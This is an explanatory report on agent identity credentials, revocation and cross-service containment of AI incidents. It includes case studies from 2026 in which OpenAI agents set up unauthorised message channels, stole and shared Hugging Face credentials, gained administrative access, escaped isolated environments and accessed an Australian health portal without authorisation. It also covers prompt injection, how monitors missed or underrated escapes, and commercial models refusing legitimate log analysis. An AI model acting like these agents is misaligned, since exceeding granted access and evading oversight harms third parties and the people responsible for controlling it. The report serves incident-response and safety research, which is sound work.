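# Agent Identity Infrastructure for Rapid Containment of Fast-Moving AI Incidents

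## What are agent credentials, and what does it mean to revoke one?

An agent credential is a piece of data that an AI agent presents to an online service to show what it is or what it may do. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and online services with little step-by-step human direction. For example, an agent can book a flight or push code to a repository, while a chatbot only returns text to its user. Revoking a credential means withdrawing it before it expires, which whoever granted it can normally do. Revocation matters for safety because one malfunctioning agent can disrupt many services at once. If those services all recognised the agent's credential, they could refuse it together, but few services can do that today.

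### One agent, three services

Suppose Claire Duval asks an agent to arrange a three-day trip to Lisbon. The agent runs on the servers of an assistant company, which builds its product on another developer's model. The agent buys a seat from an airline, a room from a hotel platform and a ticket from a train operator, and each company gives it access in a different way.

The airline uses an API key. An API (application programming interface) lets programs use a service, and the key is a long secret string that the airline gave the assistant company. The agent sends the key with every request, and the airline's server uses it to find the company's account and then sells the seat. The key has no expiry date and works until somebody replaces it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes such keys as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who has the key can use it. The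 server cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief's program that has the same key.

The hotel platform uses OAuth, a widely deployed standard that lets one program act on a person's account at another company without learning her password. The agent's software sends Duval's browser to the hotel's authorization server, which grants permissions. She logs in there and approves the request. The server returns a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token. The token is a permission, often signed, that covers certain actions and expires at a set time. Many agent programs run on users' own laptops and cannot keep a long-term secret, so a further step protects the exchange. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software generates a random string at the start,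 sends only a value derived from it, and reveals the original when it redeems the code, so that someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

The train operator offers no separate access for programs, so the agent opens the public website in a browser and signs in with Duval's user name. The operator's records therefore show a visit by Duval. The same confusion arises with APIs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, reports that services often log a call an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own calls.

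Nobody at the three companies can tell that one agent made all three purchases. The airline's key has no meaning outside the airline's database. The hotel's token has the same limit. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a new agent identity protocol, every trust domain (the systems run by one administrator) needs its own authorization server, and no domain can check another's tokens unless the two have arranged this beforehand. During an incident, an OAuth token therefore cannot link one agent's activity across different services, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it (Chan, Wei and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025). IP addresses are not much more useful, because they change and many users can share one. A name in the request is not proof of identity either, because any program can copy it.

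The hotel also has the client ID, the label a program receives when it registers with an authorization server. Many agent tools rely on dynamic client registration, which lets any program sign up automatically, and the resulting label can't be traced to a known developer or organisation. Intermediaries make tracing even harder. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth-protected tool servers and found that 81 connected onward to an outside service under a permission of their own. If an agent reached the hotel through such a server, the hotel's log would contain the server's credential.

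### An ID for the agent itself

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes filling this gap with an identity that belongs to the agent and stays with it wherever it acts. Each identity is for one instance, roughly a single user's running session with an AI system, with its own history of interaction. Two people who use the same assistant have two instances. This matters because a user's instructions, a hijacking or a malfunction can make one instance behave badly while the other works as it should.

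An ID in this framework contains an identifier, a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes, which are any information that might be relevant to dealing with that instance. For a first version, the paper tentatively suggests including a system card (the document in which a developer describes a system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. The identifier takes the form system:instance. Duval's agent might carry `assistant-4.2:7f3a91`, where the first half is common to every session of that version and the second half is unique to hers. A service could refuse only her agent by matching the whole string, or every agent of that version by matching the first half.

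A few rules determine what counts as the same agent. If the assistant company fine-tunes the system (trains it further on new data), the system half of the identifier changes. If Duval closes her session and reloads it tomorrow, the identifier stays the same, because earlier incidents still bear on the agent's later behaviour. A sub-agent gets its own identifier with a link to its parent. Users can break these links with little effort by copying the inputs of an old session into a new one by hand, which gives the new session a fresh identifier with no recorded ancestor.

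Chan and colleagues call an ID system verifiable if it withstands three attacks. In tampering, an attacker alters an ID on its way from its author to the service, perhaps to remove a link to past incidents. The encrypted connections that websites already use would prevent this. In ID spoofing, an attacker writes a new ID and claims that the assistant company created it, but the service can detect the forgery because it lacks the company's digital signature. Instance spoofing, in which an attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent, is harder to stop because the signature is valid. The defence is to bind the ID to the outputs of the specific instance, and they point to existing standards that bind signed claims about origin to images and other content. An API key has no such binding, so anyone who copies it can act under the original holder's name.

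A verifiable ID can still be wrong. Its author may be careless or dishonest, and the 2024 paper does not address whether to trust the author. It gives an example of how attributes become outdated. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card since the first release. The paper presents a design and hypothetical cases but no trial. Accordingly, it recommends only limited experiments, especially where agents move large sums or contact people, and would let agents without IDs keep using services.

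### Who does what in a revocation

Duval is the operator, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent runs. The assistant company is the deployer, the company that runs the AI system for its users. Some deployers also develop the model, but this one did not. The airline, the hotel platform and the train operator are relying services, each of which accepts some credential and decides whether to serve the agent. The issuer is the body that grants a credential and can withdraw it.

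At present, the company that issues a credential is often the one that checks it. The airline made the key that it later checks, so it can cancel the key and refuse it in one step. Under the 2024 proposal, the deployer would issue one ID for use everywhere. If the deployer withdrew that ID, the services that accept it would need to learn of the withdrawal to know to turn the agent away.

Revoking a credential means that its issuer withdraws it before it expires, so services that rely on it should refuse it. A service that is never notified of the withdrawal, or never checks for it, will keep serving the agent. Revocation also does not stop the agent itself, which keeps running on its deployer's machines and may hold other credentials. Only someone who controls those machines can end the process. Companies use both measures. In a survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds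 of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), 49 percent reported disabling identities or revoking tokens to contain an agent, and 42 percent reported shutting down the computing environment it ran in. The survey drew 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

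Quarantine is a milder, reversible measure that limits or suspends an agent while somebody examines the incident. For example, the hotel platform might let Duval's agent read and cancel its existing bookings but not make new ones until the assistant company replies.

Whether either measure stops only the intended agent depends on the credential. In the same survey, 43 percent of organisations relied on shared service accounts for their agents, and 31 percent let agents operate under human users' identities. Revoking a shared account also halts every other program that uses it. If the train operator locks the login that the agent borrowed from Duval, she cannot buy a ticket herself. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes giving each agent a separate hardware-held key at each service, linked to the human's account but revocable on its own. Duval could then keep her login when the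 agent's key is revoked, but the proposal is so far only a design.

### Linking and attribution

Linking means establishing that several actions came from the same agent, without knowing who runs it. Attribution means identifying the responsible operator or deployer.

Suppose Duval's agent gets stuck in a loop and starts booking and canceling hundreds of seats and rooms an hour. If the airline and the hotel platform have both received `assistant-4.2:7f3a91`, their engineers can compare logs, find the same string in each, and link the actions to one faulty agent. Both companies can then refuse the agent without learning Duval's name. The first half of the string points to the deployer, so they also know whom to call. To attribute the bookings to Duval, they would need the assistant company's records, which match each instance to a customer account. Whoever consults those records can then bill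 or phone her.

The train operator is in the opposite position. It has had Duval's name from the start, because the agent signed in as her, but it has no sign that an agent was at work or that the same agent was causing trouble at the hotel. If Duval runs two agents and only one has gone wrong, nobody could identify the faulty one from her name.

Usage in the literature is looser. Chan and colleagues (2025) group both tasks under attribution, though they keep the mechanisms separate. An agent ID identifies a particular instance, while identity binding authenticates a legal person, such as a human or a corporation, and ties that person to an agent or its actions. They stress that binding need not make the identity public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed.

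In practice, linking can lead to attribution. The 2024 paper on IDs says that an identifier alone reveals nothing about the user, but that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify them. Thieves might steal the deployer's database, or a government might demand it. An identifier that helps the airline and the hotel stop a faulty agent also helps them piece together its operator's itinerary, much as cookies let advertisers follow a person from site to site. Being able to link hardware evidence across services would likewise help containment, but Ganesan lists it among the design's privacy problems, which the design only partly solves.

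### What agents carry in 2026

Most agents carry no credential that several unrelated services could recognise. The credentials they do carry are easiest to measure at the tool servers they connect to. Many of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The first version of MCP required no authentication from remote servers, and a March 2025 revision added OAuth.

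Ganesan cites an analysis in which 88 percent of MCP servers needed credentials, 53 percent relied on static ones (API keys or personal access tokens that stay valid until somebody changes them) and 8.5 percent used OAuth. The analysis is Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), published by the security vendor Astrix. Its figures are less certain than they look because a language model produced them by classifying the README files (introductory documentation) of open-source servers, and Skverer cautions that the model may well have misjudged which servers need credentials at all. Zhou and colleagues instead probed live servers on the public internet, as did Padilla, an independent researcher working alone, in *Exposed by Design* (2026).

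| Measurement | What it examined | OAuth | Static keys or tokens | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | Documentation of 5,205 open-source projects | 8.5% | 53% | 26.4% unclassified |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 29.00% | 40.55% no authentication |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers | 8.2% | not reported separately | 91.8% without OAuth |

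The two counts of live servers differ by a factor of almost four, probably in part because open servers are the easiest to find and test in depth. Also, 41.6 percent of the servers Padilla confirmed in one run had vanished three days later. The larger sample from Zhou and colleagues is the better guide to remote servers. In all three counts, most servers don't use OAuth, and those that do often implement it poorly. Each of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw.

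Static keys can also leak. Ganesan cites the security firm GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million secrets newly leaked on public GitHub in 2025. MCP configuration files accounted for 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 still worked.

Something closer to a portable identity is taking shape for web traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth. Under the group's September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), automated programs sign their web requests and servers are shown where to find the public key that checks the signature. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, already recognises signed agents. Any number of services can use the same public key, so the airline, the hotel and the train operator could all have recognised the assistant company's signature. But that signature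 would not have singled out Duval's agent unless the company gave every agent its own key. Uptake was thin at the end of 2025, when ChatGPT Agent was the only product in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of prominent deployed agents, that signed its requests. A valid signature also doesn't show what kind of program sent the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity just as well as a language model can.

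## Why might shared credentials contain an incident faster than blocking agents one service at a time?

A service that blocks a malfunctioning agent protects only itself. The agent can move on to another service that has no reason to suspect it, and the damage spreads until somebody stops the agent at its source or warns the remaining services. If many services recognised the same credential, a warning from the first few could protect the rest. Few agents carry shared credentials yet, so this benefit is still mostly untested.

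### The shutdown scenario

Chan and colleagues made this argument in 2024 with a hypothetical case, based on an idea they credit to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. A user runs an agent that continually recommends things to watch and buy. The agent uses search engines, discussion forums and other services, and gives each one its ID. Then it begins to malfunction, either by chance or through prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads. Without the user noticing, it spams the forums, overloads other services and launches prompt injections against other agents.

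Each service notices the problem, flags the agent, blocks its ID and uses the information in the ID to notify the deployer. The deployer then has reports about the same ID from several unrelated services, which are harder to dismiss as a mistake than a single complaint. It investigates and, if necessary, shuts the agent down and tells the user.

A forum can already revoke the agent's API token and perhaps block the IP address behind its requests. Chan and colleagues argue that neither step keeps the agent away from services it has not used before, and that the token would not help anyone work out which agent to shut down because it is meaningful only within one service. The forum might instead alert the user, which could work with a good interface. But some users are careless or have many agents running in the background, so the paper recommends IDs as a backup.

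The services in the scenario never warn one another, so a shop that the agent has yet to visit is safe only once the deployer acts. A faster arrangement would also pass the warning directly to other services, which could then refuse the ID at first contact. This matters because deployers may not respond, as Chan and colleagues concede. The evidence on how often this might happen is weak. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries in the AI Agent Index, and 23 percent had responded by publication. A survey query is much less urgent than a report of a runaway agent, so the response rate in an emergency could be far better. But under the 2024 design the deployer also issues the ID, so if it doesn't respond, nobody else can withdraw the ID, and services could only refuse it based on each other's reports. Chan and colleagues also concede that it is unclear how much harm such disruption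 would do.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) extends the idea to groups of agents. If one agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, the links between their IDs and its own can be used to trace the task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical framework for agents in which revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it. Responders would then not have to deal with each sub-agent separately or rely on the agents to cooperate. According to the 2025 paper, IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. An oversight layer, which lets a person step in and reject an agent's actions, is useful even if only one company adopts it.

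### Where the time goes

An out-of-control system can be contained without being destroyed, as long as it can no longer operate freely (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). The time to contain an incident that spreads across services can be split into four stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | What a shared credential changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A service notices harmful behaviour | Little, unless services pool their records |
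| Link or attribute | Somebody establishes that the reports concern one agent, and who deploys it | Engineers match a string instead of comparing times, addresses and behaviour |
| Decide | Somebody with the authority orders a block or quarantine | Little, though a narrow target makes the order easier to give |
| Propagate | Other services learn of the order and refuse the agent | One notice works at every service that checks the credential |

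Some measures of speed leave out the time before an incident is noticed. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide for agents that clean up after harm, in which revoking tokens and freezing accounts both count as containment. The guide measures time from when the agent becomes aware of the problem, so an agent could score well on an incident that had gone unnoticed for a week.

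Shared credentials save the most time in linking an agent's activity across services and in spreading the decision to block it. Without a common identifier, the services would have to compare logs that record the same agent in different ways, and they would still have nothing in common to block afterward. Revocation does not spread instantly, even inside one company. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with open sessions at three internal services. Revoking its token at the authorization server leaves those sessions open if the services have cached its permissions.

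As with the Lisbon bookings, none of this requires the operator's name. The deployer knows it but can suspend the customer's account without revealing it. Finding the operator often takes longer. In another scenario in the 2024 paper, police trace the person behind a wave of scam calls and may need a warrant to read the deployers' logs. If the IDs are already blocked, that work can take weeks without giving the agents more time to act. The operator matters if they keep starting new agents, because each has its own identifier, but the deployer can suspend the account in that case too.

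### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a faulty agent has created sub-agents until 1,000 agents are running, and each carries the original agent's ID alongside its own. Every hour, each agent contacts six services it has not used before, for a total of 6,000 contacts. Individual services block the agents they catch, but this does not reduce the number of contacts, because every contact is with a service new to that agent. After 24 hours, the agents have made 144,000 contacts.

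Now suppose the services share reports. A few of them need ten minutes to notice the problem. The deployer needs two minutes to see that the reports all point to the same original agent and ten minutes to decide what to do. The notice then takes three minutes to reach the services. The cut-off comes after 25 minutes and 2,500 contacts, less than 2 percent of the day's total. If linking the reports had taken four hours instead of two minutes because they contained only timestamps and descriptions, there would have been 26,300 contacts.

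The gain shrinks quickly if some services ignore the notice. If 10 percent ignore it and the agents choose services at random, the agents still make 600 contacts an hour for the remaining 23 hours and 35 minutes. That adds 14,150 contacts, for a total of 16,650.

| Invented case | Contacts in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| No shared cut-off | 144,000 |
| Cut-off after 25 minutes, every service complies | 2,500 |
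| Cut-off after 25 minutes, 10% of services ignore it | 16,650 |
| Cut-off after 10 minutes, 10% ignore it | 15,300 |
| Cut-off after 25 minutes, 5% ignore it | 9,575 |
| Cut-off after 25 minutes, 10% ignore it, deployer stops the agents after two hours | 3,450 |

Once the cut-off is reasonably fast, coverage matters more than speed. Over a day, each additional percentage point of services that ignore the notice has about the same effect as a 15-minute delay. The deployer is still important, as the last row shows, because a shutdown at the source also protects services that check nothing.

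The example favors shared credentials by assuming that an agent loses its turn when a service refuses it. An agent that immediately tried another service would soon find the ones that ignore the notice, and if there were enough of them, the total could rise back towards 144,000. The figures also measure exposure rather than damage, because not every contact does harm.

### What the argument assumes

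This kind of cut-off works only if agents present credentials, services check them, someone shares the reports, and someone decides whether to cut the agent off.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documentation that 21 of its 30 agents disclose AI use by default, and six agents explicitly imitated ordinary Chrome browser traffic. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, notes that their IP addresses and browser labels look like those of human visitors, and that voluntary signing schemes do not help detect agents that choose not to identify themselves.

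One example is Muse, a shopping agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026. Meta wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell programs by name which pages to leave alone. Amazon's file turned away 99 named agents, but Meta had published no name for Muse that Amazon could add. Amazon still blocked Muse on September 20, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). A large company can evidently detect an agent that has no identifier, but it then has no identifier to share with smaller shops that can't detect the agent themselves.

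A credential achieves little if nobody verifies it. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that 80 percent of agents do not identify themselves properly and 80 percent of sites do not verify them. DataDome sells bot protection and so benefits from alarming numbers, but other evidence also suggests that checks are weak. Amazon's terms now require agents to include an identifying text snippet in their requests, which Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares to asking people for their names at an unmonitored door. Blocking an agent by such a label could cut off the wrong one, and the faulty agent could evade the block by changing its label.

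Reports would also have to reach people who can use them. A deployer often cannot see the harm its agent does elsewhere. If agent A passes an infectious prompt to agent B, A's deployer does not see what happens to B. So Chan and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper that those affected, including other agents, file incident reports. Some civil society groups already collect reports about AI incidents, but no mechanism commits governments or companies to respond to them. Companies may also keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers could flood a reporting system with false reports to hide a real one. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, like that used in aviation, to make companies less hesitant.

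The last assumption is the easiest to overlook because it holds automatically inside a single company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that an organisation with sole authority over a system operates all the controls itself. Once a customer or supplier brings their own agent, someone else controls part of the system. When Claire Duval's agent books her trip to Lisbon, the airline can refuse it and the assistant company can stop it, but neither can make the hotel act. Services may also disagree about whether an agent is a problem. While Amazon was blocking Muse, Shopify confirmed that Muse could make purchases through its platform, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. That dispute was over commerce and customer data, and services would probably disagree less about an agent that was plainly malfunctioning.

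A team can also agree on the facts and still make a bad decision. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a team of AI agents handling a simulated security incident. The analyst correctly identified the compromised machine and objected that the lead had isolated a different one. The lead refused to change the target, and the final record still listed the wrong machine. This is only one case, but a shared credential would not have helped, because the team had already found the right target.

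### Knowing which agent to stop

In 2026 CrowdStrike launched a kill switch that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the corporate network. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, raised a more basic objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that stopping an agent is easy compared with "knowing which one to stop, in time". If he is right, a credential that speeds up the cut-off saves only minutes at the end of a process that may take days.

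Parnes is talking about two problems, noticing that something is wrong and then working out which agent is responsible. A credential helps with the second, which is largely solved when several services have logged the same verified ID. CrowdStrike's customers have less need of this because the tool already monitors the agents inside their own organisation, but a forum can't monitor a stranger's agent that way.

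Shared credentials could also help services detect a faulty agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each service investigates any visitor that sends it more than 50 malformed requests an hour, and a faulty agent sends ten an hour to each of 40 services. No single service would investigate, but if the services added up their counts for the same ID, they would see 400. However, they would have to share records about agents that nobody yet suspects, and those records would also show what the agents' operators were doing.

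Speed also depends on how much evidence a decision requires. A service can justify a quarantine on weaker evidence than a permanent ban because it can lift the quarantine later. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes narrowing what an agent may do when stopping it outright would be costly, on terms the parties have agreed in advance. Settling the rule beforehand can remove most of the delay. The same paper cites NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when the agent tries to leave its boundary. However, leaving a boundary is much easier to define and detect than spamming a forum.

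The objection is strongest where agents use someone else's credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised communication channel and around 700 of them joined the attack, according to an investigation by the research organisation METR cited in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. Revoking the agents' own IDs would not have closed those accounts, so Hugging Face would also have had to cancel the stolen credentials. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents never left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped them all there once it had identified them.

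## How long did it take to trace and stop the agents in the 2026 incidents?

Tracing and stopping the agents took from a few hours to almost three months. In July 2026, Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems after about two days, but almost another week passed before anyone knew whose agents they were. In September, OpenAI noticed a stray agent within 15 minutes and then needed about two and a half hours to stop it. An Australian government agency learned in September of an intrusion that had happened in June.

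Each delay falls mainly in one of the four stages of containment: detection, attribution (or linking), decision or propagation.

### Hugging Face cuts the agents off

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker, a server that processes uploaded datasets, at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access to several of the company's server clusters, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to notice the intrusion, choose a response and carry it out before Sunday morning.

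The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction. That was about 46 hours after the first command, or three and a half times as long as the agents had needed.

Most of the delay seems to have been in detection. Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze the company did not combine them or raise their priority in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery to correlating those signals, with a language model helping to separate real alerts from noise. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the weekend added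 some delay, although the company does not say how much.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. When it disclosed the incident on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. This supports the claim that a relying service can act before an attack is attributed. However, these steps protected only Hugging Face, and the agents kept running at OpenAI.

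Hugging Face also lost time to safety measures on other companies' models. Its staff wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours with it, and say the work would usually take days.

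### Almost a week without a name

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It was asking as a customer, because neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on July 20, partly by luck. The day before, an alert had led OpenAI to look into unusual activity on its research systems. Its responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the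 Black Hat security conference.

The stolen credentials served the purpose of an agent ID. Both companies had the same unusual strings in their records, and comparing them showed that they were investigating the same incident. But they made the comparison only because OpenAI happened to ask for a replacement. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, or whether the name alone would have pointed to OpenAI.

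The match to OpenAI came four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure and almost a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. This is the clearest attribution delay in the 2026 cases, and it mattered because the agents had not stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates their renewed activity against OpenAI's internal networks to July 13 through July 19. If Hugging Face had been able to identify OpenAI on July 13, a phone call might have ended that activity up to six days earlier.

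### OpenAI stops its own agents

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 about unusual activity by accounts tied to Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test environments. Five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37, responders began stopping the evaluation runs of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

That interval includes the time spent on both linking and deciding, because responders had to connect the alert to ExploitGym before they could stop the right runs. The agents kept working in the meantime. One created an administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. In the first hours of July 20, responders also shut down six groups of containers the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to pass messages, and removed 22 administrator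 accounts. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

Stopping the evaluation did not stop the internal research model that had driven most of the intrusion. OpenAI was using several versions of this model. By July 23, it had reports that all workloads involving the model's family were shut down. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference related to the model or to models derived from it. It is unclear how this order relates to the earlier shutdown. On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

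The cut-off took three days to reach most of the family and nine to reach the last known checkpoint. OpenAI controlled all the machines involved and needed no outside company's cooperation, so the delay seems to have come from working out what was running and where. If a cut-off had to reach many independent companies, each would have the same problem.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to act before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

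The June 27 failure was in decision-making. Detection and linking had worked, and an agent ID would not have told the responders anything more that they needed to know. OpenAI acted eight days later, on July 5, after the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. It took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the staff who led that response did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.

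OpenAI's response on July 5 also shows that revoking a credential achieves little if agents can keep looking for another route. The company removed the shared credential that many test environments had used, rebuilt the server, and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the public internet again by a different route, without the credential.

OpenAI argues that its newer monitoring, which uses language models to read the reasoning its agents write while they work, would have prevented much of this. It says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to catch these behaviours, so the incident isn't a fair test of it. The security team also might not have stopped the agents after being paged, since a similar team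 let the June run continue.

OpenAI's new rules address that second problem. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. It expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also plans to spell out who may pause a run, isolate a system or notify outsiders. Under the new rules, uncertainty about the June run would have been a reason to stop it.

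### What an agent ID would have changed in July

An agent ID would probably have changed little at Hugging Face. The agents logged in with Hugging Face users' credentials, so their requests looked like those of the users. OpenAI had not meant these agents to reach outside services, so it would have had little reason to issue them an ID for that purpose, and nothing would have forced them to show one if they had it. A deployer can also sign traffic as it leaves the company's network, but these agents went out through a path that was supposed to be closed.

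Hugging Face could have required an ID from every automated visitor. That would have stopped the agents, at least until they stole an ID, but it would also have blocked ordinary users' scripts, which log in with the same kinds of credentials.

The attribution delay is the strongest argument for agent IDs. If the agents had shown an ID that named their deployer, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it found the intrusion. That would have saved at most six days, from July 13 to July 19, assuming OpenAI had acted on the call at once. Its decision on June 27 makes that less certain.

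IDs might have been more useful inside OpenAI. Many test environments shared one Artifactory credential, so responders could not use it to tell agents apart. If each agent had had its own credential, they might have connected the July 19 alert to ExploitGym in less than five and a half hours. IDs that recorded the model version might also have exposed the last checkpoint before July 29, if somebody had registered it.

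The stolen credentials would have needed revoking in any case. Hugging Face had issued the ones for its own service, so OpenAI could only ask it to replace them.

### The September training run

OpenAI detected its next publicised failure much faster. On September 20, an agent in a training run tried to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. OpenAI's monitoring caught this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that. The run still continued for about two and a half hours. These figures come from OpenAI's own report, as described in the Romanian Mediafax article *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

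The automatic shutdown system failed, so engineers had to stop the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, an Israeli report that cites Fortune. At least part of the delay therefore came from carrying out the stop. Some may also have come from deciding to stop the run, because OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening. In the terms used for shared credentials, this is the simplest form of propagation failure, in which one company's stop command did not take effect on one run.

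The monitor was watching a known run on OpenAI's own machines, so attribution took no time and an agent ID would not have helped. The monitoring beat the 30-minute goal OpenAI had set in August, but the response fell well short of the rule that staff should pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The 15-minute figure may overstate how well the monitor performed. When OpenAI looked further, it found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way, and the monitor had rated some of these cases less severely than it should have. When an agent did not find what it was looking for, reviewers also sometimes assumed that its attempt to get out had failed, even though its requests had left the isolated environment.

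OpenAI paused training of its latest models after the incident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI now monitors all training runs, not just deployed models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That could explain why detection time fell from days in July to minutes in September, though one run is not enough evidence to be sure.

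Even this flawed response would have taken less than the 13 hours that the July agents needed at Hugging Face. Detection was fast because the monitor ran alongside the agent. In July, Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own servers.

### The Medicare portal

The longest documented delay involved an agent that had probably finished its work within hours. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice.

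According to Mediafax, OpenAI found the case on August 11 while reviewing its models' past activity. That was 54 days after the access, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia 30 days later, on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the total.

The email then went unread for 35 and a half hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, where the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. local time, and the agency's cybersecurity team found it in a daily check of the inbox. Staff began validating the report the following Monday, September 14. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after the email arrived, and the Prime Minister's office and several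 national cybersecurity officials learned of the case nine days after it arrived. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until a briefing with OpenAI on September 22, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

Detection took up most of the time before the email. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the access as it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would ask why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Attribution was immediate because OpenAI found the case in its own records.

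Over the next 30 days, OpenAI was slow either to decide to notify the agency or to act on that decision. Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company's protocols had fallen short. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, which puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". But the framework covers when OpenAI tells the public, so it doesn't explain why the company waited a month to tell the agency.

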